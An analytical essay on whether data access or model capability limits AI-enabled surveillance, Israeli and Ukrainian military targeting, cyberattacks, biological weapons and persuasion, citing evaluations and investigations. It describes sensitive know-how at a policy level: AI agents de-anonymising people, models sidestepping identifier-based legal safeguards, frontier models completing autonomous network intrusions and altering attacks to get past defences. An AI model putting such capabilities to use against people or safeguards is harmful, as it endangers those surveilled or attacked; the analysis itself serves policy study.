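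### What police and spies use language models for

Intelligence agencies say little about how they use AI. Amodei wrote that US national security agencies used Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, relies on leaks, procurement notices and public statements. It quotes the heads of the CIA and Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, who said in 2024 that their agencies used AI for tasks "from summarisation to ideation" and to find key information in large volumes of data. The NSA and MI5 had lacked the staff for these tasks. The agencies have not published any measure of how much more they now find.

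The same report describes a US programme from early 2025, reportedly called "Catch and Revoke", that used AI to review foreign students' social media accounts. The posts already existed, but without AI, officials would have needed a great many people to read them.

The evidence on Chinese police is weaker. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a user with apparent links to a Chinese government body had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to track journeys by Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. The request does not show that anybody built the system. Police who have both sets of records also don't need a language model to compare them, as Xinjiang's 2017 lists demonstrated.

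Language models may also weaken the legal rules that limit what agencies do with data they hold. Scott explains that under Section 702, a US law, agencies intercept foreigners' communications and also pick up those of Americans who talk to them. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Patel, 2026) examines the rules meant to protect those Americans. To find a particular American's messages, an analyst must enter a name, email address or other identifier, and the system records the search. But a model can search by meaning, so if an analyst asks who is organizing a protest, the model can return an American's messages even though nobody entered that person's name.

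Intelligence reports also replace Americans' names with labels such as "USP1", and analysts must formally request the name. Patel argues that a model could work out the identity from the rest of the report, as Lermen's agent did with the interviews, without leaving an obvious trace. In both cases the rule depends on people needing an identifier to find someone. A better model therefore weakens a legal limit as well as a technical one, without any change in the law.

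### Does AI make databases cheaper to join?

If models can also build the integration pipelines, the shortage of data infrastructure might actually be a shortage of model capability. Kugler, in *Could AI Supercharge the Government Surveillance Stack?*, writes that older surveillance had a "silo problem" because licence plate readers, face databases and social media tools were separate, and people had to connect them by hand. Sarah Hamid of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told him that the technical bottleneck has moved from collecting data to how fast it can be analysed. She describes a model that could find everyone who attended a protest and show where else they appear in a city's camera footage.

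For record linkage, there is good reason to believe this. In the earlier example of a file of 100 million people, agreement on birth date and surname gave odds of only 0.23 to 1 that two records belonged to the same person. A third field would settle the question, but older software could use only fields that somebody had already put in a column. Suppose a caseworker's note in one file and a police report in the other both mention that the person works as a baker. If the two notes would agree on this for 80% of true matches, but for only one in 200 pairs of different people, the odds rise to:

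odds = 0.23 × 0.80 / 0.005 ≈ 37

That is a probability of about 97%. The agency already had the information, and the model turned it into a field that the software could compare. Lermen and colleagues' method does this with dozens of weak clues at once, which is why it did much better than a method limited to fixed attributes.

At $1 to $4 per person, running the agent on all 1.28 million people in ICE's request to the tax authority would cost about $1.3 million to $5.1 million. That is a fraction of what ICE is paying for ImmigrationOS, which suggests that matching itself need not be expensive. Many of these people will have written little in public, so the agent would do worse on them than on programmers with long posting histories.

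Lermen and colleagues, however, tested only part of what an agency has to do. Their software worked on posts and profiles that the researchers had already gathered. An agency must first obtain each file, find out what its columns mean, and keep the connection working when another department changes its system. AI agents can write much of the code for this and read any documentation, but they cannot sign an agreement between two departments. As models make the software and some of the staff work cheaper, permissions make up a larger share of the remaining obstacles.

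### What better software cannot supply

People who think data is the limit can accept all of this and reply that no model can create a sensor or a right to access data. Before a model can search a city's camera footage for protesters, the city has to install cameras, keep the recordings, and let the police search across them. Hamid herself notes that searching across datasets used to require a warrant or a specific lead, which is a legal limit rather than a technical one.

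Schneier unintentionally gives another example. He expects microphones in homes to do for spying what cameras did for surveillance, but says the conversations heard by voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa "just aren't being saved yet". A better model would therefore have no recordings of speech at home to analyze. The Stasi had a cruder version of this problem. Ordinary East Germans did not have telephones, so, as Jedlitschka points out, its phone taps mostly recorded diplomats and international calls. More analysts could not have made those taps pick up conversations held in person.

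The leaked British documents show both kinds of shortage in one country at nearly the same time. Better software would have helped MI5 most, because it could not read what it collected. The police needed access to data, since GCHQ noted in 2012 that they faced "a significant decline" in their ability to intercept communications as people moved from ordinary phone calls to internet services. GCHQ said it was "not dependent" on a new surveillance law itself. To help the police, it used a programme called MILKWHITE, which gave police forces, MI5 and the tax authority access to its store of records on people's online activity.

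Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) support this reply in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, which compares six AI systems used by governments from the United States to China. They looked for features that helped the systems serve authoritarian ends, and found centralized administrative data that officials had repurposed for law enforcement, gaps in regulation, and human checks that users ignored. They had expected these features to differ strongly between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both. The study is weaker evidence about what a stronger model would add, because it examined systems already in use, such as the Xinjiang platform and Flock's number plate readers, and did not compare them with similar systems running better or worse models.

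Models can replace some missing records by guessing. Just Security notes that studies have found models can infer a person's political views from writing that does not state them. A government with enough text might therefore not need a register of party membership. Such guesses work best where there is a reliable record to check them against. Patel points out that if a model flags someone as a future attacker and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something else prevented the attack.

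## What limits AI targeting in war?

Between a sensor and a strike, soldiers have to collect information, store it, combine it, nominate a target, check the nomination and attack. The slowest step sets the pace, much as the scarcer input does in the minimum formula for data and models:

strikes per day = min(targets nominated, targets checked, targets located, attacks possible)

Speeding up any other step only lengthens the queue in front of the slowest one.

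Gaza is the best-documented case, but most of the evidence comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to journalists anonymously. The army disputes much of what they said. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully check such accounts unless the army gives them access to its systems.

### Storing a population's phone calls

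Israel controls Palestinian telecommunications infrastructure and has long intercepted calls, but for years it lacked the storage to keep most of them. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance*, the army's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, once stored the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects. After it began using Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, it kept millions of calls a day from much of the population, usually for about a month. Straight Arrow News' *‘A million calls an hour’* puts the total captured between 2022 and July 2025 at over 200 million hours.

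At this step data infrastructure was the limit, because no model can analyse a call that has not been stored. But storage alone would have left the unit with a backlog far worse than MI5's. One person listening for 2,000 hours a year would need 100,000 years to hear all the recordings. An Associated Press investigation cited by Fortune found that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted material, which it could then cross-check with its own targeting systems. The army's use of commercial AI rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Three Unit 8200 sources told the Guardian that the cloud archive had helped the army prepare airstrikes, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

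### A language model for spoken Arabic

Unit 8200 also used intercepted calls to train its own language model. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* quotes a lecture by intelligence officer Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who introduced himself as head of the project. He said the army set up a team after ChatGPT's release in 2022 and imagined replacing all its intelligence officers with AI agents. The team made little progress at first. OpenAI refused to let the unit build its model into an offline system, and the models available at the time could process formal Arabic but not the dialects people speak on the phone.

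Public data could not easily solve the second problem, because transcripts of everyday Arabic conversation hardly exist online, but Unit 8200 had recordings. One source said the unit trained its model on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. At 150 words a minute, that would be about 11 million hours of speech, or one-eighteenth of the audio the unit had captured by July 2025. Another source said that even a call from someone waiting outside a school, which has no intelligence value, was "gold" for training. The archive therefore supplied both training and operational data, as police video did for Chinese face-recognition companies.

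The project needed expertise as well as recordings. It progressed quickly only after the war brought in reservists who had built language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. The model was still being trained in the second half of 2024, and it is unclear whether the army has deployed it.

Smaller language models were already being used in the West Bank to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and sort them. Commanders who knew no Arabic could read the results without waiting for Unit 8200's language centres. Intelligence sources said that arrests became significantly more frequent as a result. If so, a shortage of translators had been limiting arrests and better models removed that limit, as critics of the marginal claim would predict. But the sources gave no arrest figures, and one said that sometimes a division commander simply "wants 100 arrests per month". The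 army did not answer specific questions and said that professionals oversee any use of such tools to ensure accuracy.

### How Lavender picks people

Lavender is an Israeli army program that rates how likely each person in Gaza is to be a militant. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six intelligence officers, reports that the program scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. The officers said the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

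Lavender learned from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for similar people. A book by Unit 8200's commander describes such a machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of incriminating features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

Human Rights Watch (2024) identifies the probable method as "positive unlabeled learning", in which the program has examples of militants but no confirmed examples of civilians. Everyone else is simply unlabelled, and some of them are militants too. A standard correction for the missing labels is:

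share who are militants = share on the known list / share of all militants who are on the list

Suppose that 4% of people with a certain pattern of contacts are on an army's list of militants. If the list covers one militant in twenty, 80% of the people with that pattern are militants (0.04 / 0.05). If it covers one in ten, only 40% are. The army can't tell from the list alone how many militants are missing from it, so it has to estimate or assume that number, whatever algorithm it uses.

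The correction also assumes that the militants on the list are typical of those missing from it. That was doubtful here, because Lavender was meant to find junior operatives, and a senior officer, B., said that Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. A source who worked with the data science team said that the training data also included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. A stronger model trained on that data would have flagged civil defence workers more reliably.

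About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found that it had marked 90% of them correctly. The army then let officers act on its output without examining the underlying intelligence. If that precision held for all 37,000 people Lavender marked, about 3,700 of them did not belong on the list.

That is about 0.16% of the remaining population. The precision is high because the army was looking for tens of thousands of people. In the earlier example, where police search for 100 people in a million, the same error rate would give a precision of only about 6%.

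If the sample had 300 people, chance alone would give the 3,700 figure a range of roughly 2,500 to 5,000. The larger problem is that the staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which one source called "a vague boundary", and that officers kept moving the threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets they attacked people with lower scores, and that a broader definition of an operative added police officers and civil defence staff. The precision found in one sample is therefore weak evidence of the precision of the lists that officers produced later.

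The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. This seems to conflict with a February 2023 presentation, cited by Human Rights Watch, in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology.

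### Twenty seconds per target

In earlier wars, an officer had to confirm that a target was a senior militant, find his home and establish when he was there. This was manageable for a few dozen commanders. After 7 October the army decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank, and its analysts could no longer keep up. Unit 8200's commander had anticipated this problem in his book, where he described people as a "bottleneck" in producing and approving targets. The army's decision to target so many people created the bottleneck that Lavender, an AI system, then eased.

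B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to make sure the target was a man. At that speed, 37,000 checks take 206 hours. If each check had taken an hour, 100 officers working eight hours a day would have needed 46 days. An army that had just mobilized its reservists could probably have found those officers. One source who defended the practice said it wasn't worth spending an officer's time on a junior militant. The software made it possible to rank a whole population, but much of the speed came from the decision to spend so little time checking its results.

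The brief check also could not catch what B. described as the most common mistake. A militant would give his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, and the army would bomb that person instead.

The army says that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently. According to the AI Incident Database, the army acknowledged in November 2023 "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

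### From a name to a house

Once officers had approved a target, they had to find him. The army's surveillance systems could link almost everyone in Gaza to a family home, and a program called Where's Daddy? alerted an officer when the target's phone entered his. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. UN figures are consistent with a policy of striking homes. Of those killed in the first month, 6,120 people, more than half the total, belonged to just 1,340 families.

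Bad data caused errors at this step that better models could not easily correct. Human Rights Watch argues that phone location is too imprecise for such strikes, especially when people swap phones and lose power. It also found data that the army had apparently published by mistake, covering each of the 620 blocks into which it had divided Gaza. The population figures matched a census about ten years old. The army apparently combined such data with phone tracking to estimate how many civilians remained in each block.

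Suppose a block had 5,000 residents and 1,000 phones, and 200 of the phones still connect to the network. A planner who assumes the other 800 left with their owners would estimate that 1,000 people remain. If half of those 800 phones have flat batteries and their owners stayed, the true number is 3,000. More capable software would still need data from another sensor to tell a dead phone from one whose owner had fled.

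The last limit was on the attacks themselves. Sources said that the army used unguided bombs on junior targets to save expensive ones, and one described "another 36,000" targets waiting. Rules on civilian deaths also limited attacks. B. said that it became "really difficult for us to attack" when commanders cut the number of civilian deaths allowed per strike on a junior target from 15 to five, and that they later raised it again. The army denies setting such limits in advance and says that it assesses every target individually and mostly uses precision-guided weapons.

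By the time the officers spoke to +972 Magazine, the army had stopped the mass bombing of junior militants in their homes. The officers attributed this partly to American pressure and the number of bombs it used. They also said the army's databases had become less useful for finding people because most homes had been damaged or destroyed and almost everyone had been displaced.

### What Microsoft switched off

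In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew services from Unit 8200, a rare case of a supplier removing surveillance infrastructure from an army. Unit 8200 had time to prepare, which weakens the case as a test of how much the infrastructure mattered.

Microsoft (2025) said in May that it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, but that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. On 6 August the Guardian reported on the archive of calls, and Microsoft opened a new review nine days later. *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, possibly before the review began. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the army responded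 to the journalists, and there is no public confirmation that the data arrived there.

On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. This was seven weeks after the Guardian's report, so the archive was probably already empty when Microsoft cut off the storage. Nobody outside the army knows how quickly the unit replaced the AI services.

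The withdrawal was narrow. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says that the company still supplies Israel's defence ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reports that the restrictions are complicating a US case against Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, whom prosecutors accuse of joining the 7 October attacks. He has asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings. If the report is right, moving the archive caused some difficulty, though a problem with court evidence doesn't mean that Unit 8200 lost the use of its recordings.

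Microsoft could not easily have acted sooner, because its privacy rules stopped it from looking at what customers stored. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not access. In *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, Davies and Abraham (2026) report that the inquiry examined whether some staff in Tel Aviv had divided loyalties between the company and the army. In December 2026, two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to examine Microsoft's handling of Palestinian data. Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026) reports that the company's Dutch data centre hosts an Israeli military app for tracking Palestinians' movements.

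The episode resembles ICE's loss of the tax addresses because both agencies had an alternative. Although very few companies can store 200 million hours of audio, Unit 8200 needed only one of them to agree.

### Small models on Ukrainian drones

A drone that flies into a tank needs much less data about people than Lavender does. Commonly, the pilot flies the drone towards the vehicle and selects it on a screen. A vision model on the drone then tracks the vehicle and steers the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The model has to follow a shape through a video, which doesn't require identifying anyone.

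AI targeting takes little computing power. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian military deploys models with millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models are about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest large language models and run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer that the paper describes as roughly 14 times less powerful than the company's H200 data-centre chip.

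Training is cheap as well. Suppose that a model needs 10 billion operations to process one image, that its developers show it a million images 100 times each, and that a training step costs three times as much as processing an image:

10¹⁰ × 10⁶ × 100 × 3 = 3 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is about 33 million times less than the 10²⁶ operations above which a 2023 US executive order required companies to report a model.

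The images are harder to get. Oleksandr Dmitriev, founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. An army that has not fought in this war cannot collect such footage itself, and people still have to mark the vehicles in it before a model can learn from it. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country would let allies train their models on its combat data. An ally can thus gain much of the benefit of the sensors without flying the drones, and Ukraine cannot easily take that benefit back once the ally has trained a model.

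Other targets can be photographed in peacetime. Gupta and Reddie also cite Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A missile with such a model could in principle aim for the radar rather than the middle of the ship. A navy would still need satellites, aircraft or other sensors to locate the ship and get the missile close enough to use the model. The dataset's existence also doesn't mean that any weapon carries a model trained on it.

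Gupta and Reddie use these cases to criticize compute-based controls. The cases show that AI far below the frontier can be militarily useful, which supports the sufficiency claim for this task. They are less informative about the marginal claim, because they do not show how often the models fail in snow, under camouflage nets or against decoys. A larger model might do better in those conditions, and the chip a drone can carry limits the size of its model.

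How much a model's reliability matters depends on whether a person or the weapon picks the target. Suppose a road has 190 civilian vehicles and ten military ones, and a model detects 95% of the military vehicles but mistakes 3% of the civilian ones for military. On average, it would flag 9.5 military vehicles and 5.7 civilian ones, a precision of 62.5%. If a pilot picks the targets, the false alarms mean only a few extra glances at a screen. A drone that picks its own targets, a kind of weapon that Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon ruled out, might attack the civilian vehicles.

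### Do commercial models contain targeting data?

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that data can also spread targeting ability less visibly, through commercial AI models. Companies train these models on personal information scraped from the web or bought from brokers, the same kind of information that military surveillance and targeting systems depend on. Researchers have shown that attackers can recover some of a model's training data by querying it, so an enemy might learn about a population from a chatbot even if the law barred it from buying the underlying records. Khlaaf and colleagues add that attempts to make models "unlearn" personal data have not reliably worked, and they propose keeping such data out of commercial training sets.

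The argument depends on what a model needs to know to help find a target. Khlaaf and colleagues' main precedents are Lavender and two related Israeli systems, which they acknowledge are not commercial language models. Lavender scored people using the army's current surveillance data. Another of their examples is a system that identified strangers seen through smart glasses. A face-search service found web pages showing the person, and the model then worked out a name and job from those pages. The names came from outside the model, as they did when Lermen's agent searched the web.

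What a model has memorised is also a poor guide to where somebody is now. In Gaza, even the Israeli army's databases lost much of their value when people fled their homes, and a commercial model's training data may be months or years old. Memorised facts would be more useful for learning about the jobs and associates of officials and other people with a large public record. That could help a spy, although the spy could look up most of it without a model.

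Khlaaf and colleagues have a stronger case where a model has learned a skill from personal data. The people whose calls Unit 8200 used were not necessarily under suspicion, and an officer might never ask about any of them, but the model learned from their conversations to understand others who speak the same dialect. Another agency that obtained a copy of the model would gain that ability without tapping any phones, although it would need its own intercepts to find anyone. It might also extract fragments of private calls unavailable elsewhere.

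The American examples also mostly involve connected data. In 2024 the defence contractor Primer advertised a platform that wrote targeting reports from open-source intelligence, meaning public material such as news and social media posts. A Microsoft pitch instead suggested that images generated by OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers recognize things on the battlefield. Neither company was proposing to retrieve information about a person that a model had memorized in training.

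At the time, the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were "not recommended for operational use cases". But by early 2026, Claude was running on the military's classified networks. A model on such a network can read intelligence that no company could have put in its training data. Personal data memorised by the model therefore matters less for the Pentagon's own targeting, though an adversary without good intelligence might still find it worth extracting.

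## Does the claim hold for cyberattacks, biological weapons and persuasion?

Surveillance and targeting depend on records about people because they are ways of finding people. AI safety policy focuses at least as much on harms where the link to data is less obvious. Someone breaking into a company's network has no use for a population register, and neither does someone trying to make a pathogen. We can still apply the same test, which is whether success rises more when a given model gets more data or when a better model gets the same data.

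### Cyberattacks

An attacker usually has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. Most of the information needed is easy to get. The code of much important software is public, and an attacker can install many other programs and study how they behave. Model capability should therefore be the limit, and we can check this directly with tests from 2026 that gave successive models the same tasks.

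*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to exploit the same flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had since fixed. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to take over without help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers The Last Ones, a range with a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

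| Test | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for the same Firefox flaws | Claude Opus 4.6: 2 in several hundred attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 181 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | Claude Opus 4.6: 16 | Claude Mythos Preview: 22 |
| Completed runs that solved Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol: none | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

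The models in each row had the same targets, so better information about the targets cannot explain the improvement. The newer models may have had better training data, but that counts here as part of model capability.

Long attacks magnify small differences between models. If a model completes each of 32 steps with probability p and gets only one try at each, then:

chance of finishing = p³²

This is 19% when p is 0.95 and 72% when p is 0.99. Real models can retry a failed step, so the formula underestimates how often they succeed, but it helps explain how a network that has never been beaten can be beaten every time within a few months. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model's median successful attempt took 15.4 hours and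 cost $168.

The timing also supports this conclusion. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The next two leading models exceeded that trend. Public code did not become noticeably easier to obtain during that period.

Missing information does not necessarily stop a strong model either. Anthropic tested its models on 21 flaws in Windows, whose source code is not public, and Mythos Preview built a complete attack for eight of them.

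But spending changed along with capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on exploits. Companies using the model also reported far more flaws in their own software, but they had up to $100 million in free credits for the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

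These tests also don't measure how much access matters, because nobody varied the access while holding the model constant. In a cyberattack, the useful operational data is mostly about the target, such as passwords, maps of its network, or an existing way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error gave the models more access to Zero Energy's internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold. AISI plans to test starts from outside and inside the network separately, which would show how much a foothold helps.

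Zero Energy also had no security staff to notice the intruder and respond, so the results may not carry over to a well-guarded company. However, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that frontier systems could sometimes alter their attacks to get past a computer's defences.

The attacks that organizations now report are much less sophisticated. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. They used ready-made hacking software with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. These tools search quickly and exhaustively, so they can find a forgotten key in minutes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

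A model well behind the frontier is therefore enough against careless targets, and AI has mainly saved attackers time. This is a version of the sufficiency claim, with badly secured networks taking the place of data infrastructure. Data can also replace skill, since an attacker with a valid password may not need an exploit. In the summer of 2026, models from four leading developers reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most of them got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

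Attackers may soon be able to compromise better-defended targets. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. No open model had matched Mythos Preview at the time of the comparison, so the next gap could be longer.

### Biological weapons

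In biology, the scarce data describes organisms rather than people, and it matters mostly for training models. Biological AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations or to design new sequences. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which discusses a report by the US National Academies, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein structures. A new dataset can therefore improve a model considerably, as police video improved the models of Chinese face-recognition firms.

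A developer can therefore make a model less dangerous by withholding data. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in California, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. Its developers planned to let anyone download it and did not want it to help someone design a dangerous human virus, so they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. As intended, Evo 2 performs badly on those viruses.

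In the most careful experiment on this approach, reported in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Before training some of them, they removed text that might teach the model about biological threats. A keyword search flagged about 8% of the documents. In the stricter version, the researchers removed all of these. In the milder one, a small AI classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

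The filtered models performed much worse on the sensitive topics and as well as the others on everything else. The filtering also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, whereas safeguards that developers add after training typically fail within a few hundred steps. Later training can still partly undo the effect of filtering, in both biological models and language models.

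This may not fully carry over to leading models. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless topics related to biological threats. Their unfiltered model got about 50% right, and guessing among four options would give 25%, so filtering could lower the score by only about 25 points. A much larger model might also infer the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

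A more basic weakness is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Operational data then makes up for the training data the developer removed. Filtering one model is of limited use while the documents are easy to find online, which is an argument for controlling the data itself.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the safety levels that laboratories already use. Each type of data gets a level based on how much training on it would add to a model's dangerous abilities, and higher levels bring tighter restrictions. A companion article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), notes that more than 100 researchers had already endorsed an appeal to prevent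 misuse of such models. The proposal would leave most biological data open and protect only a narrow band, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

US government data is a separate problem because agencies hold it in unconnected databases under incompatible agreements. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) recommends unifying access under a single set of tiers. That would make the data more useful to everyone who gets access, so the tiers would need to reliably keep out people who might misuse it.

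*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* comes close to making the policy claim for this field. It suggests that data controls "may be among the most high-leverage interventions available" because computing power and programming skill are now so widely available. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it is more plausible for data that does not exist yet. Nobody can recall a dataset once it is on the open web, so new controls would have little effect if the public data is already enough to train a dangerous model.

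Controls could also slow good research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that the system might have restricted much of the early work on how mutations changed the virus's behaviour. Vaccine developers needed that kind of information quickly. A fast route for emergencies might avoid the delay, but regulators would have to set it up before the next outbreak.

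All of this may matter less than laboratory work. A would-be attacker who has a pathogen's genome still has to get materials, grow the organism, keep it alive and spread it. Scientists learn much of this by practice, and written instructions tend to leave out the small adjustments that make a procedure work. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and several trained scientists, tried to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin, but those attempts are not known to have killed anyone.

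In a mid-2025 experiment, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of standard biology tasks. It randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

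Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of getting a working design and a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work:

chance of success = chance of a design × chance of completing the laboratory work

0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%

A perfect design tool would raise the overall chance of success to 5%, while raising the laboratory figure to 50% would raise it to 25%. With these invented numbers, a model that could coach people well in laboratory work would be much more dangerous than one that could only design sequences, however much sequence data the second model had.

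The trial used models that are now well over a year old, so current models might help novices more. It also provides little evidence about skilled groups. A state laboratory with experienced virologists already has the laboratory skill the novices lacked, and might instead be limited by a lack of specialised data or of a better biological model. The evidence suggests that laboratory skill is the main limit for novices, but there is hardly any public evidence about what limits experts.

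### Persuasion

Personal data ought to matter most for persuasion. In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Many people have since feared that campaigns will use such data to tailor each message to its reader, and language models have made it easy to write a different message for everybody.

The largest test so far found that giving a model information about the person it is talking to makes it only slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and whether it had information about the person. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a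 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with a control group's.

| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Extra training for persuasion | up to 51% more |
| A better persuasion strategy in the instructions | up to 27% more |
| Ten times the computation used to train the model | about 1.6 percentage points more |
| Information about the person | less than 1 percentage point more |

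The effects of extra training and personal information are measured in different units, but if a conversation moves opinion by 10 points, the best extra training would add about five points and personal information would add less than one.

The extra training did need data. One method trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies, using records of earlier conversations and how far each had changed the person's mind. A developer can collect these records by paying people to take part, without profiles of individual voters. The most successful instructions were to give plenty of facts and evidence. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

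Other studies mostly agree. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that messages a model tailored to each reader's traits and beliefs persuaded little better than one generic message. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. So the choice of model matters, though the differences may reflect how each company trains its chatbot more than raw capability.

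The main evidence on the other side comes from a smaller experiment by Salvi and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When the researchers gave GPT-4 its opponent's age, education, politics and a few other facts, the odds that the opponent would agree more with it after the debate were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage. The 81% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 161%, and I put more weight on the larger study, which had over 80 times as many participants.

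A chatbot that people use every day could collect far more data about them than the models in these experiments had, so personal data might still matter more in ordinary use.

Outside an experiment, people's attention may be the scarcest input to political persuasion. Researchers can pay people to sit through a political argument, but a campaign has to find people who will do it without pay.

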